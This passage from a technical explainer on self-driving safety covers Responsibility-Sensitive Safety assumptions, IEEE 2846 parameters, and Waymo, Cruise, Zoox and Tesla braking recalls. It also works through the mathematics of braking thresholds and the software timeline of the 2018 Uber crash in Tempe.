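But the proof holds only while its assumptions do. If the front car brakes harder than $a_{front}$, the cars may crash. The original argument also assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear one, and Koopman and colleagues found that the formula can fail when it does not. If the front car brakes at only 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8, the formula gives a gap of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of the front one. But the rear car starts braking later and would hit the front car before stopping, so it needs a gap of nearly 2 metres. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for such cases.

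### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because the values determine what every driver may expect of every other. They describe a trade-off between soundness and usefulness: a high value for $a_{front}$ is seldom wrong, but it makes the car overcautious. If the value is infinite, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the 40-metre gap grows to 65 metres.

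Regulators have set very few of these numbers. In an overview of its standard on the subject, the engineering association IEEE (2022) could cite only two precedents, both for automated lane keeping. German rules let a vehicle assume that the one in front will brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using that figure would lengthen the two gaps in the example to about 45 and 27 metres. A United Nations regulation classes any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, so a car that keeps the shorter gap by relying on braking at 6 m/s² will need an emergency manoeuvre whenever the car in front stops hard, and the driver behind will have to cope with it.

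The standard, IEEE 2846, came out in April 2022. For a set of common situations, it lists the properties of other road users that a developer has to put a limit on. When the vehicle follows another road user, the property is how hard that road user may brake. When it drives alongside one, the properties include sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. For a person crossing the road, they include speed and how quickly the person may turn. The standard gives the limits as symbols, without values. The limits should reflect what is "reasonably foreseeable", which IEEE defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence", but IEEE does not specify how high a rate must be to count as credible.

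One developer could assume that the car in front brakes at up to 6 m/s² and another could assume 10, and both would have considered the required property. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², the first developer's vehicle would keep a distance of 32 metres and the second's would keep 45. IEEE's overview presents 2846 as the only standard that offers a framework for acceptable risk, which may be fair, but whoever chooses the values decides how much risk is acceptable.

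The range is wider still for pedestrians. IEEE's review of 30 technical documents found average speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s at crossings, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for a jaywalker and one running speed of 12.4 m/s. A pedestrian 3 metres from the car's path would reach it in 2 seconds at the lowest speed and in a quarter of a second at the highest. A designer who allowed for the highest speed would have to make the car crawl past every pavement. At the other extreme, Uber's designers had made no provision, before the Tempe crash, for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

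IEEE has since added a guide to choosing and validating the values, IEEE 3321-2024, and has approved an amendment to the standard itself. According to IEEE's working group, the standard still does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and following it does not guarantee a safe system.

### When the road changes the numbers

Even a regulator free to choose any value for braking would struggle to pick just one. The main criticism from Koopman and colleagues is that nobody in the rear car knows how hard either car can brake. (Intel, Mobileye's owner at the time, funded their work and employed one of them.) The leader may have better tyres than expected, and the follower may have worn brakes or have just driven through a puddle. On a snowy road, the leader can brake hard in a cleared wheel track while the follower, slightly to one side, slides on ice. If the rear car in the worked example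 could brake at only 2 m/s², it would need 96 metres.

Koopman and colleagues calculated following gaps for two cars at 25 m/s under different combinations of grip, and the results ranged from 1.4 to 727 metres. Always leaving the longest gap would be safe, but other drivers are unlikely to tolerate it on a warm summer day.

They propose splitting the operational design domain into many small ones, such as dry and flat roads or icy hills, each with its own limits and proof. The vehicle switches between them as conditions change. They acknowledge that the uncertainty remains, but all of it now concerns whether the vehicle has picked the right domain.

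*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates that choice. Every two seconds, a model trained on images and text uses the front camera view to label the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting. A fixed table converts the labels into two numbers, one for grip and one for how reliably the vehicle can see ahead, that scale the RSS limits. The controller, which runs 20 times a second, must stay within those limits. In simulation, the system completed every trial, outperforming a conventional controller with fixed limits. However, the safety guarantee now depends on the labels being correct. The model can label a road surface only as dry, wet or snowy, so it has no label for black ice, which looks much like a wet road.

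### Merging cars, swerving cars and hidden people

Other drivers are also more likely to merge into a long gap. If a 5-metre car merges into the middle of a 40-metre gap, it leaves 17.5 metres in front and behind. Under RSS, the driver who merged has cut in dangerously and would be responsible for a resulting crash. The car behind still has to drop back to a safe distance, which opens another long gap.

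It is less clear how often this would happen. Forty metres at 20 m/s is a two-second gap, which is shorter than the three seconds often recommended in the United States. Drivers in American recordings fell short of the three-second rule by about 10% on average, according to *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022). But more than a third of the vehicles in the Munich group's motorway recordings broke a far more lenient rule, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that motorway drivers commonly keep gaps much shorter than 1.5 seconds. So in dense traffic, a two-second gap would probably be unusually long.

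RSS's designers reply that they meant it to be useful as well as safe, and that its parameters can differ between robots and people. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up, adds that the original distance assumes one pattern of braking and that other patterns can give the same guarantee. A quicker response also shortens the distance, by about 3 metres for each tenth of a second in the 40-metre case. Vehicles that leave part of their computing to remote machines are at a disadvantage, because any network delay adds to their response time. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to this design.

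A short gap is a problem if the car in front swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car. Suppose the rear car keeps a gap of 22 metres and can brake at 6 m/s², and the car that swerves is 5 metres long. The rear car then has 27 metres in which to stop. It travels 10 metres before it starts to brake, and hits the stationary car at 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h. RSS permits this gap because it lets the rear car assume that the driver in front is also keeping a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that such a crash may have no clearly responsible party, since the driver who behaved badly was not involved in the collision. They argue that nobody could drive normally on a motorway while expecting every car they follow to be hiding a stopped one.

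Hidden road users raise the same difficulty. At a blind junction, a hidden car could always be going fast enough to make pulling out unsafe, so RSS caps the speed that the self-driving car must assume for hidden vehicles. The self-driving car must then creep forward slowly enough to cope with anything below the cap. RSS also lets it assume that a child behind a parked car will not jump out in front of it. This is uncomfortably close to the hypothetical case of Nolte and colleagues, in which the specification was flawed because it ignored people between parked vehicles. A designer could set the cap to allow for a child at walking pace, but neither RSS nor IEEE 2846 fixes a value, though IEEE 2846 does list hidden road users as a separate situation.

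Koopman and colleagues suggest that the vehicle's assumptions should depend on context. It would treat a child running out as unlikely in the middle of the night and as more likely when children are nearby. If a ball rolled into the street, it would slow to a crawl. Careful people drive this way, but for the vehicle, someone has to list the cues in advance.

### Being responsible and being able to avoid it

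In RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if it did not respond properly. If a pedestrian waiting at a red light steps out when a car is already too close to stop, the car is not responsible, because it had priority and was entitled to assume that the pedestrian would stay on the pavement. One objection is that a company's cars could satisfy every formula and still injure people whom more cautious cars would have avoided hitting.

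The fifth rule partly addresses this. When somebody else has failed to respond properly, the vehicle must brake or swerve to avoid a crash if it can do so without breaking its obligations to anyone else. That duty begins only once the situation is dangerous, so it does not require the vehicle to slow down earlier because the pedestrian looked distracted.

Three papers from 2026 separate the two ideas in different ways. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replays a simulated crash with the other vehicle's movement unchanged, but makes the tested vehicle brake along its original path. If the collision no longer happens, the tested vehicle could have prevented it. The replay tries only braking, so it gives a lower bound on the number of preventable crashes, because steering might have avoided some of the others.

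*ScenePilot* (2026) calls RSS distances "intentionally conservative" and, to find difficult test cases, replaces them with the physical limit, which is the distance needed if both vehicles react instantly and brake as hard as they can. Two cars with equal speeds and equal brakes would then need no gap. RSS classifies a wide range of gaps, from that limit up to the 40 metres of the worked example, as dangerous even though a crash is still avoidable.

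*Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) replaces fixed rules with a model that learns from recordings of human driving how far each road user tends to deviate from its preferred course to keep everyone safe. This should predict people's behaviour better than a rule about who ought to give way, but it is a weaker basis for deciding what a vehicle owes others, because if drivers habitually force cyclists to give way, the model will assign most of the responsibility to cyclists.

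### The towed pickup

RSS guards against the hardest braking its designers consider reasonable. Driving software also has to forecast what others are most likely to do, and those forecasts contain their own assumptions. Two recalls concern vehicles made of two linked parts.

The first is the recall that followed when two Waymo vehicles hit the same towed pickup, minutes apart, in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. The tow truck was driving straight along the center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. The first Waymo vehicle came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck did not stop, so the pickup was still across both lanes when the second Waymo vehicle reached it. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds, neither Waymo vehicle had a rider, and nobody was hurt.

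Waymo has not published the assumption that failed, but its wording suggests that the software treated the angle between the pickup and the truck as temporary and expected the pickup to line up behind the truck. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the failure to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. According to Waymo's recall report, the pickup stayed at an angle because the wheels on its rearmost axle were turned. The assumption is usually right, since a trailer swings out in a bend and then straightens, and Waymo judged the chance of meeting a combination like this one to be exceptionally low.

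Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between December 20, 2023 and January 12, 2024, a month before it filed the recall. The filing describes the remedy only as a new software release. NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024) requests an amended report that names the component and explains how Waymo identified the affected vehicles, but it does not ask what the new software predicts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Waymo changed its forecasts for all towed vehicles or added a special case for those towed at an angle.

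### The articulated bus

On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of a city bus at about 10 mph. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which covers 300 vehicles, gives three conditions for the failure. The car first detected both sections. The bus then pulled out from its stop, and its rear section completely hid the front one. Within a few seconds, the bus slowed close to the car.

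In this case the company stated the assumption. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the software recognised that the bus could bend and so predicted that its rear section would follow the path of the front one (Claims Journal, 2023). Once the front section was out of sight, the software acted as if it were still moving forward and taking the rear section with it. The rear section was in plain view and slowing down, but the car braked too late.

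The assumption usually holds because the two sections are physically joined, and a bus that has just pulled out normally keeps going. *Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis in response to crash with bus* (Wessling, 2023) reports that Vogt also pointed out that Cruise's cars had driven more than a million miles without a driver and had no other collision of this kind. But many of those miles probably came before the faulty behaviour, which Cruise had introduced in a software release on January 12, only ten weeks before the crash. A change to prediction software also led to Waymo's later school bus recall. Cruise's simulations also showed that a similar crash was very unlikely, even in nearly identical conditions. But Vogt himself called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable", which is hard to say of the tow truck's.

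Cruise updated its vehicles two days after the crash and reported that the same scenario would not recur. Its filing, too, describes the remedy as "a new release" without explaining what changed. The company had already recalled 80 vehicles in 2022, after a crash that injured two people, because the software could mispredict the path of an oncoming vehicle.

A following-distance check like the one in RSS might have helped with the bus, since it applies to the rearmost point of a vehicle and allows for hard braking regardless of what the software predicts. But the check would still have needed the right speed for the rear section. If the software had taken that speed from its estimate for the hidden front section, the check would have failed in the same way.

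## Setting thresholds for braking, stopping and ignoring

The Cruise car had a clear view of the rear of the bus, but the evidence is often poorer. A dark patch on the road may be a pothole or a shadow, and the vehicle has to brake, slow down or drive on before anyone can know which. Designers decide in advance how the vehicle will respond by setting thresholds, the values at which the software switches from one response to another. With the same sensors and detection software, lowering the threshold for braking reduces missed hazards but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite.

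### When braking is worth it

Let *p* be the probability that the object ahead is a real hazard. Braking for nothing costs $C_{false}$, failing to brake for a real hazard costs $C_{miss}$, and a correct decision costs nothing. The expected cost of braking is then $(1-p)\,C_{false}$, and the expected cost of driving on is $p\,C_{miss}$. Braking is the cheaper choice when

$$p\,C_{miss} > (1-p)\,C_{false}$$

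Adding $p\,C_{false}$ to both sides and dividing gives the rule:

$$p > \frac{C_{false}}{C_{false} + C_{miss}}$$

The probability of a hazard above which the car should brake depends only on how bad missing a hazard is relative to braking for nothing. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing a hazard is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

### Why most alarms are false

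Suppose a fleet encounters 100,000 objects that may be hazards, and its software sorts them into four groups by the probability that they are. The numbers are invented, and we assume the probabilities are accurate.

| Probability of a real hazard | Objects | Real hazards | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90,000 | 9 | 89,991 |
| 0.5% | 9,000 | 45 | 8,955 |
| 5% | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

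With a false alarm costing 1 and a missed hazard costing 1,000, four possible thresholds give these results:

| Brake above | False alarms | Missed hazards | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (always brake) | 99,851 | 0 | 99,851 |
| 0.1% | 9,860 | 9 | 18,860 |
| 1% | 905 | 54 | 54,905 |
| 10% | 50 | 99 | 99,050 |

The rule's own threshold, 0.1%, gives by far the lowest overall loss, but it makes the car brake unnecessarily 70 times for every real hazard. Real hazards are rare among doubtful objects, so any threshold cautious enough to catch most of them will mostly catch harmless objects. The frequent false braking therefore doesn't show that the detector or the threshold is bad.

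Passengers would hate this car's frequent false alarms. In a trial with 1,000 doubtful objects, raising the threshold to 1% would cut false alarms from about 99 to 9, while the expected number of extra missed hazards would be 0.45. There is a 64% chance that the trial would include none of these extra misses, in which case the change would look like a pure improvement.

Raising the threshold might be an improvement. If a missed hazard is only 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold is about 1%, where the total harm is 6,305, compared with 10,760 at the cautious setting. But the engineer can't justify the change by a drop in complaints alone, and needs an argument about how bad a missed hazard is relative to a false alarm.

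### Following traffic, gentle braking and waiting

The simple rule treats braking for a real hazard as free. In traffic it isn't, because the driver behind may not stop in time, whether or not the hazard is real. If *R* is the expected cost of being hit from behind, the rule becomes

$$p > \frac{C_{false} + R}{C_{false} + C_{miss}}$$

Suppose a motorcyclist is following closely, and hard braking carries a 2% chance of a collision that costs 500. *R* is then 10, and the threshold rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. The car should now drive past objects in the 0.5% group, although it should brake for them on an empty road. If *R* is greater than $C_{miss}$, as with a plastic bag, the threshold exceeds 100% and the car should not brake hard no matter how certain the detection is.

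A car can also brake gently. Leaving *R* aside again, suppose gentle braking costs 0.2 when the alarm is false and cuts the cost of a real hazard from 1,000 to 300 because the car arrives more slowly. Two thresholds then replace the single one at 0.1%. The car should ignore anything below about 0.03%, slow gently up to about 0.27%, and brake hard above that. This removes most of the needless hard braking between 0.1% and 0.27%, and the car responds to some objects it would otherwise have ignored.

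The third option is to wait for more evidence. If the next camera frame shows something ten times as likely to come from a real hazard as from a harmless object, a 0.5% probability of a hazard rises to nearly 5%. But software that mistakes a shadow for a hazard in one frame will often do so again in the next, so ten frames may provide little more evidence than one. The car also gets closer to the object while it waits. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), it needs 37.5 metres to stop if it brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s², and 15 metres if it brakes as hard as it can, at 7.5 m/s². If an object comes into view 60 metres ahead, the car can wait 1.5 seconds and still stop comfortably. After 3 seconds, it has to brake as hard as it can. Uber's designers built a fixed one-second delay before hard braking into the test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

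### The utility pole

The "damage score" in Waymo's pole recall looks like an estimate of $C_{miss}$, though Waymo has not published how it calculates or uses the score. If an object's score is lower than the penalty for avoiding it, the vehicle will drive into the object despite having detected it correctly.

On May 21, 2024, the vehicle was pulling over at low speed with no passengers. A hard road edge in the map presumably keeps the vehicle from crossing it, whatever the score of the objects behind it. That edge was missing from the map, so the score was the main protection left.

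Waymo's filing included the condition that there was nothing else nearby to avoid. This suggests that its vehicles had missed other poles partly by luck, because a wall or a parked car stood beside those poles. Counting the poles they passed safely would therefore have overstated how well the software handled poles.

Waymo updated the software in all 672 affected vehicles by June 3 to improve the response to "pole or pole-like permanent objects", and by June 6 all of them were using a map with the missing edges added. If Waymo had repaired only the map, the low score would still have been a problem wherever the map had another gap. The software repair probably covers bollards but may not cover fire hydrants or low walls, depending on what counts as pole-like.

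### Gates and chains

Eight days before the pole crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo vehicles that hit stationary objects. The agency cited seven collisions with gates or chains between December 2022 and April 2024. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo filed, the company later told the agency about nine more, the last on December 11, 2024. Nobody was hurt in any of the sixteen collisions.

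Waymo attributed the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded to the detection. These are two different faults, and a reviewer who checks only the planner's threshold can miss the first. A chain across a driveway is thin and returns little light to a laser sensor, so perception software that discards faint detections as noise may discard the chain too. Suppose it drops everything below 1%. A planner that brakes above 0.1% then never receives the objects in between, so it can't weigh the harm of hitting them, and the vehicle's effective threshold is 1%. In the invented example, the fleet would miss 54 hazards while its designers believed they had set it to miss nine.

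Waymo had identified chains and gates as "an area for improvement" before NHTSA asked, and had updates in progress. It credits the fix to a software release that began rolling out on November 7, 2024, and had reached the whole fleet by December 26. The last collision happened between those dates, and Waymo did not report which version that vehicle was running. The following May, it decided to recall 1,212 vehicles to meet its reporting obligations. Waymo says the release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but does not claim that it ended them, which may accurately describe the effect of moving a threshold.

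### Water on fast roads

Gentle braking is a poor compromise when the hazard is a place the car should not enter at all. In the flood recall of May 2026, the vehicle slowed but drove on. Slowing was worthwhile in the invented example because it removed most of the harm, but in deep water a current can carry off a slow car as well as a fast one. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that the flood swept the empty vehicle into Salado Creek in San Antonio.

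In a statement published by Traffic Technology Today, Waymo described the problem as "specific to higher-speed roadways". The company has not explained why speed mattered, but the extended rule offers a possible reason. Stopping on a fast road is itself dangerous, so *R* is higher there, and a designer who allowed for that would require stronger evidence of deep water before ordering a stop. That reasoning is sensible, but the mistake would be to continue into the water when the evidence fell short, instead of slowing early enough to stop at its edge.

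Waymo's interim restrictions on where and when its vehicles drive did not change how the vehicles make this decision, but made them less likely to face it. NHTSA required an amended report in its May 11 letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), because Waymo had not yet described a final remedy.

But a weather restriction also has a threshold, and nine days later it was too high. On May 20, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory, one of the inputs Waymo uses. Waymo told the city's newspaper, AJC (2026), that one vehicle needed recovery and that the water had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others. It did not answer when the paper asked how a vehicle would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as flooding from a burst water main.

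One of the paper's videographers was riding in a Waymo that day, and a trip that should have taken 20 minutes took two and a half hours. By her account, the car got stuck in water three times. The second time, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. The third time, it chose the lane with deeper water while other cars were getting through in the lane beside it. Driving in at normal speed doesn't match the defect in the recall, in which the vehicle detects the water and slows down. If her account is right, this looks more like a failure to detect the water or judge its depth, and a better rule about stopping would not have helped.

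Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio had been suspended since late April. In TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, called the pause responsible in the short term but said a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather.

The opposite error occurred on November 18, when a Waymo vehicle stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street in San Francisco. The water had flooded two lanes, and the vehicle blocked one of the few that traffic could still use (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Several other Waymo vehicles caused jams elsewhere in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day, which *Bay Area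 Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (CBS News, 2026) attributes to heavy rain and local flooding. Five days later it paused service in San Francisco again, this time in advance of forecast heavy rain and exceptionally high tides. The mayor had announced the pause the night before (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

It is unclear whether new software made the vehicles stop in November or whether they had always stopped on slower streets. Either way, blocking a lane is much better than driving into a creek. But stopping causes more disruption as the fleet grows. The rule treats each decision separately, while in a storm every vehicle in the city faces the same decision within an hour. Ten stopped cars can close a street where one would have left room to pass.

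### Tesla: thousands of complaints, no crashes

Unwarranted braking has produced far more complaints than missed hazards have. On February 16, 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y. The opening document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), reports 354 complaints in nine months about cars that braked at highway speed for no visible reason, often repeatedly in one drive, which owners called phantom braking. These were driver-assistance systems, so a human was supposed to supervise and could override the brakes with the accelerator.

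The agency closed the case more than four years later, on June 29, 2026, without requiring Tesla to do anything. By then the investigation covered 695,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) records 1,182 complaints to the agency and, with duplicates removed, about 25,900 incidents in all, or roughly one for every 27 vehicles. Most of the incidents came from Tesla's own files. There were no crashes or injuries. A typical complaint described the car slowing by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road.

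Those figures vary widely. Losing 10 mph in three seconds is gentle braking, at about 1.5 m/s², while losing 20 mph in one second would be close to an emergency stop. NHTSA had tried to narrow this down in its *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), which asked Tesla for the speeds, duration and deceleration in 148 recorded clips of false slowdowns. The closing document does not give the results.

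A change of sensors may be part of the explanation. Tesla stopped using radar alongside cameras in mid-2021, and NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in the company's data coincided with that switch. Radar can confirm that the road ahead is empty when a shadow looks solid on camera. Without radar, the same threshold could produce many more false alarms.

Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, but complaints are a poor measure of how often a problem occurs. NHTSA observed that they rose around recalls, press coverage and the opening of its own investigation, so some of the decline could be due to owners losing interest. The figures also do not show whether Tesla reduced false alarms by improving detection or by tolerating more missed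 hazards. NHTSA closed the case on the basis of "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers" and added that this was not a finding that no defect exists.

### Zoox: few cases, real injuries

Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, had far fewer incidents but a worse outcome. NHTSA opened an investigation on May 10, 2024 after two motorcyclists rear-ended Zoox vehicles that had braked suddenly. Both riders had minor injuries. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024), both crashes happened in daylight and inside the operational design domain, while the vehicle was driving itself. The agency concluded that hard braking by the Zoox system had contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries.

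Zoox recalled 258 driving systems in March 2025, having updated them all by the previous November, because they could brake hard unexpectedly in two situations. One was when a cyclist was "in or near an adjacent crosswalk", as Claims Journal (2025) reported. The other, described in NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025), was when a motorcyclist approached fast from behind. In that case the software "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked hard, according to the recall text quoted in NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025). A motorcycle closing in from behind should raise *R* and make a car more reluctant to brake, but the Zoox vehicles braked in response, which could cause the collision the software had predicted.

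Following distance helps to explain why the Teslas were not hit. If the driver behind copies a slowdown after a delay, the gap between the two vehicles shrinks by the drop in speed multiplied by the delay. When a Tesla loses 20 mph (8.9 m/s) and the driver behind reacts in 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by about 13 metres, but a driver keeping a two-second gap at 65 mph starts with 58 metres. When a car brakes from 25 mph to a standstill, the same reaction time shortens the gap by 17 metres, and a rider one second behind has only 11. Tesla drivers could also cut the slowdown short, and complaints typically described them doing so.

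A later Zoox recall concerned the opposite error. Above 40 mph, the vehicle could make "an inaccurately confident prediction" about a car edging out of a driveway and then be unable to avoid it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*. There is no evidence that the earlier repair caused this problem. Still, anyone approving a change to reduce hard braking should ask how many hazards the vehicle missed before and after the change.

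### How to review a threshold

A reviewer can start with the data engineers used to tune the threshold. Test sets often contain a far higher share of hazards than the road does, because engineers would learn very little per hour of work from a set with 149 hazards in 100,000 objects. Suppose half the objects in a test set are real hazards, and the software gives one object a 90% probability of being a hazard. At the base rate in the example, the same evidence on the road would mean a probability of only 1.3%. A threshold copied from one setting to the other would be wrong by a large factor. Changing the sensors has a similar effect, as Tesla's change may have shown, and so does moving to a city with more chains across its driveways.

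Any probability threshold for braking implies how much worse it is to miss a reason to brake than to brake for nothing. In LAV, the open-source system that stopped for a red truck on a roundabout, the threshold of 0.1 implies that a miss is nine times as bad. Raising it to 0.5 prevented the false stop in simulation, but implies that the two errors are equally bad, which few people would defend for red lights. The network's output may not be an accurate probability, in which case the threshold implies some other, unknown ratio. It also matters who bears the harm. Passengers feel the false alarms and complain to the company, but the motorcyclist behind and the pedestrian ahead are not its customers, so the harm to them is easily left out.

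The reviewer should also check what the vehicle does just below the threshold. If it stops fully for a detection at 0.11% but doesn't respond to one at 0.09%, a small error in the estimate can determine whether it stops. Braking gently in between makes the change less abrupt, and is useful if slowing down reduces the harm. Estimates also vary from frame to frame, so a car with a single threshold may brake, release and brake again. Engineers usually deal with this by setting a lower threshold for releasing the brakes than for applying them, which adds a second number to review.

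For the flood recall, this means testing on both sides of two thresholds. Waymo has not published the speed limit at which a road counts as "higher speed", or how much evidence makes water "potentially untraversable". A useful test would put the vehicle on roads with limits just below and just above the first threshold, with water slightly too shallow to trigger the warning and then slightly deeper, and record where it stops.

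## The fatal crash in Tempe in 2018, step by step

The best-documented example of badly chosen braking rules is the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an automated vehicle. A test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit her at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018. Uber had fitted its own automated driving system to a Volvo XC90, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it.

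The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, built a timeline of the crash from data that Uber supplied. The timeline appears in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and in its *Vehicle Automation Report*, which focuses on the software. The automated driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and inspectors found no mechanical defect that could have affected the vehicle.

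### What the software recorded

The vehicle was in the right-hand of two through lanes, travelling just under the 45 mph limit. Herzberg came from the median on its left and crossed the start of two left-turn lanes, then the left through lane, before entering the vehicle's lane. The road was dry and lit by street lights. The radar first detected her when she was about 107 metres away.

The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and its goal, which depended on the class. For example, it normally gave a vehicle in a travel lane the goal of driving along that lane.

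| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left through lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
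| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the vehicle's lane | Plans to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane | Recognises an emergency and withholds braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The vehicle had slowed a little by then, mostly because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

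At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass Herzberg on the right, the direction she was walking. The plan would have worked for a stationary object. Three-tenths of a second later, she was fully in the vehicle's path and it no longer had room to steer round her.

### Why the software never predicted her path

Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's tracking history. Uber's engineers may have reasoned that a new class could mean a new object, or that positions recorded under the wrong class were unreliable. But the lidar could still measure Herzberg's position correctly when her class was wrong. At a walking pace of 1.5 m/s, she moved about 4.5 metres sideways, more than the width of a lane, between the first detection and when the software first classed her as a bicycle. Neither cars nor bicycles normally cross a road sideways at that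 speed.

Herzberg had just entered the left through lane 3.9 seconds before the impact. If the software had simply assumed that she would keep walking straight at 1.5 m/s, it would have predicted that she would reach the vehicle's lane less than three seconds later, before the vehicle arrived. Instead, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car would. By then, the software had classified her as a vehicle for long enough to use some of her movement history, but the goal it assigned to vehicles seems to have outweighed her sideways movement.

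Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the vehicle's path. Autoware similarly lets the vehicle pass closer to "unknown" objects than to parked cars. In both systems, the designers specified less caution around objects the software had not identified. This prevents needless reactions to litter and sensor noise, but it also reduces caution around a person the software has failed to recognise.

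The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross the road, but only from their observed movement and only if it kept detecting them as a pedestrian, and it never classed Herzberg as one.

Uber knew that people crossed roads outside crosswalks, but its software specification left this situation out. Its operators practised for it on a closed course with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians, and several operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. When the city later counted pedestrians on this stretch of road, it recorded 66 in a day, although a nearby concert probably raised the number.

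### The rules for an emergency

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. The low jerk limit made the brakes come on gradually. The software responded to an emergency in stages:

1. It withheld braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During this second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.
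2. If the hazard remained, it calculated whether braking within the two limits could still prevent a collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It did not use the full permitted braking merely to make the collision less severe.

The definition in the first stage makes the second stage almost useless against a real hazard. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) and is 24 metres, or 1.2 seconds, from a stationary obstacle. Stopping in time takes steady braking of about 8.3 m/s², which is above the limit, so the software waits. A second later the obstacle is 4 metres away and stopping would take 50 m/s², about five times the acceleration of gravity. Unless the obstacle moves or the software changes its estimate, stopping will take far more braking after the wait than before it. The software would therefore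 brake hard only if the emergency had become easier to avoid during that second.

The 8.3 m/s² figure also shows that the collision was "unavoidable" only within limits that Uber had chosen. Tempe police calculated that the vehicle could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or 9.0 m/s², on that stretch of road. Brakes need a moment to take effect, so an immediate emergency stop might still have ended in a collision, but at low speed.

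### What earlier braking would have changed

The following calculations are based on the NTSB's figures, but the NTSB did not publish the calculations themselves. They assume that the vehicle would otherwise have continued at a steady 20 m/s, ignoring its slowing for the turn.

One second of suppression uses up 20 metres of road. Removing it would not have been enough on its own, though, because of the jerk limit. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and the vehicle had only 1.2 seconds left. The speed lost in a time *t* while the braking is still building up is

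$$\Delta v = \tfrac{1}{2}jt^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 \times 1.2^2 = 3.6 \text{ m/s}$$

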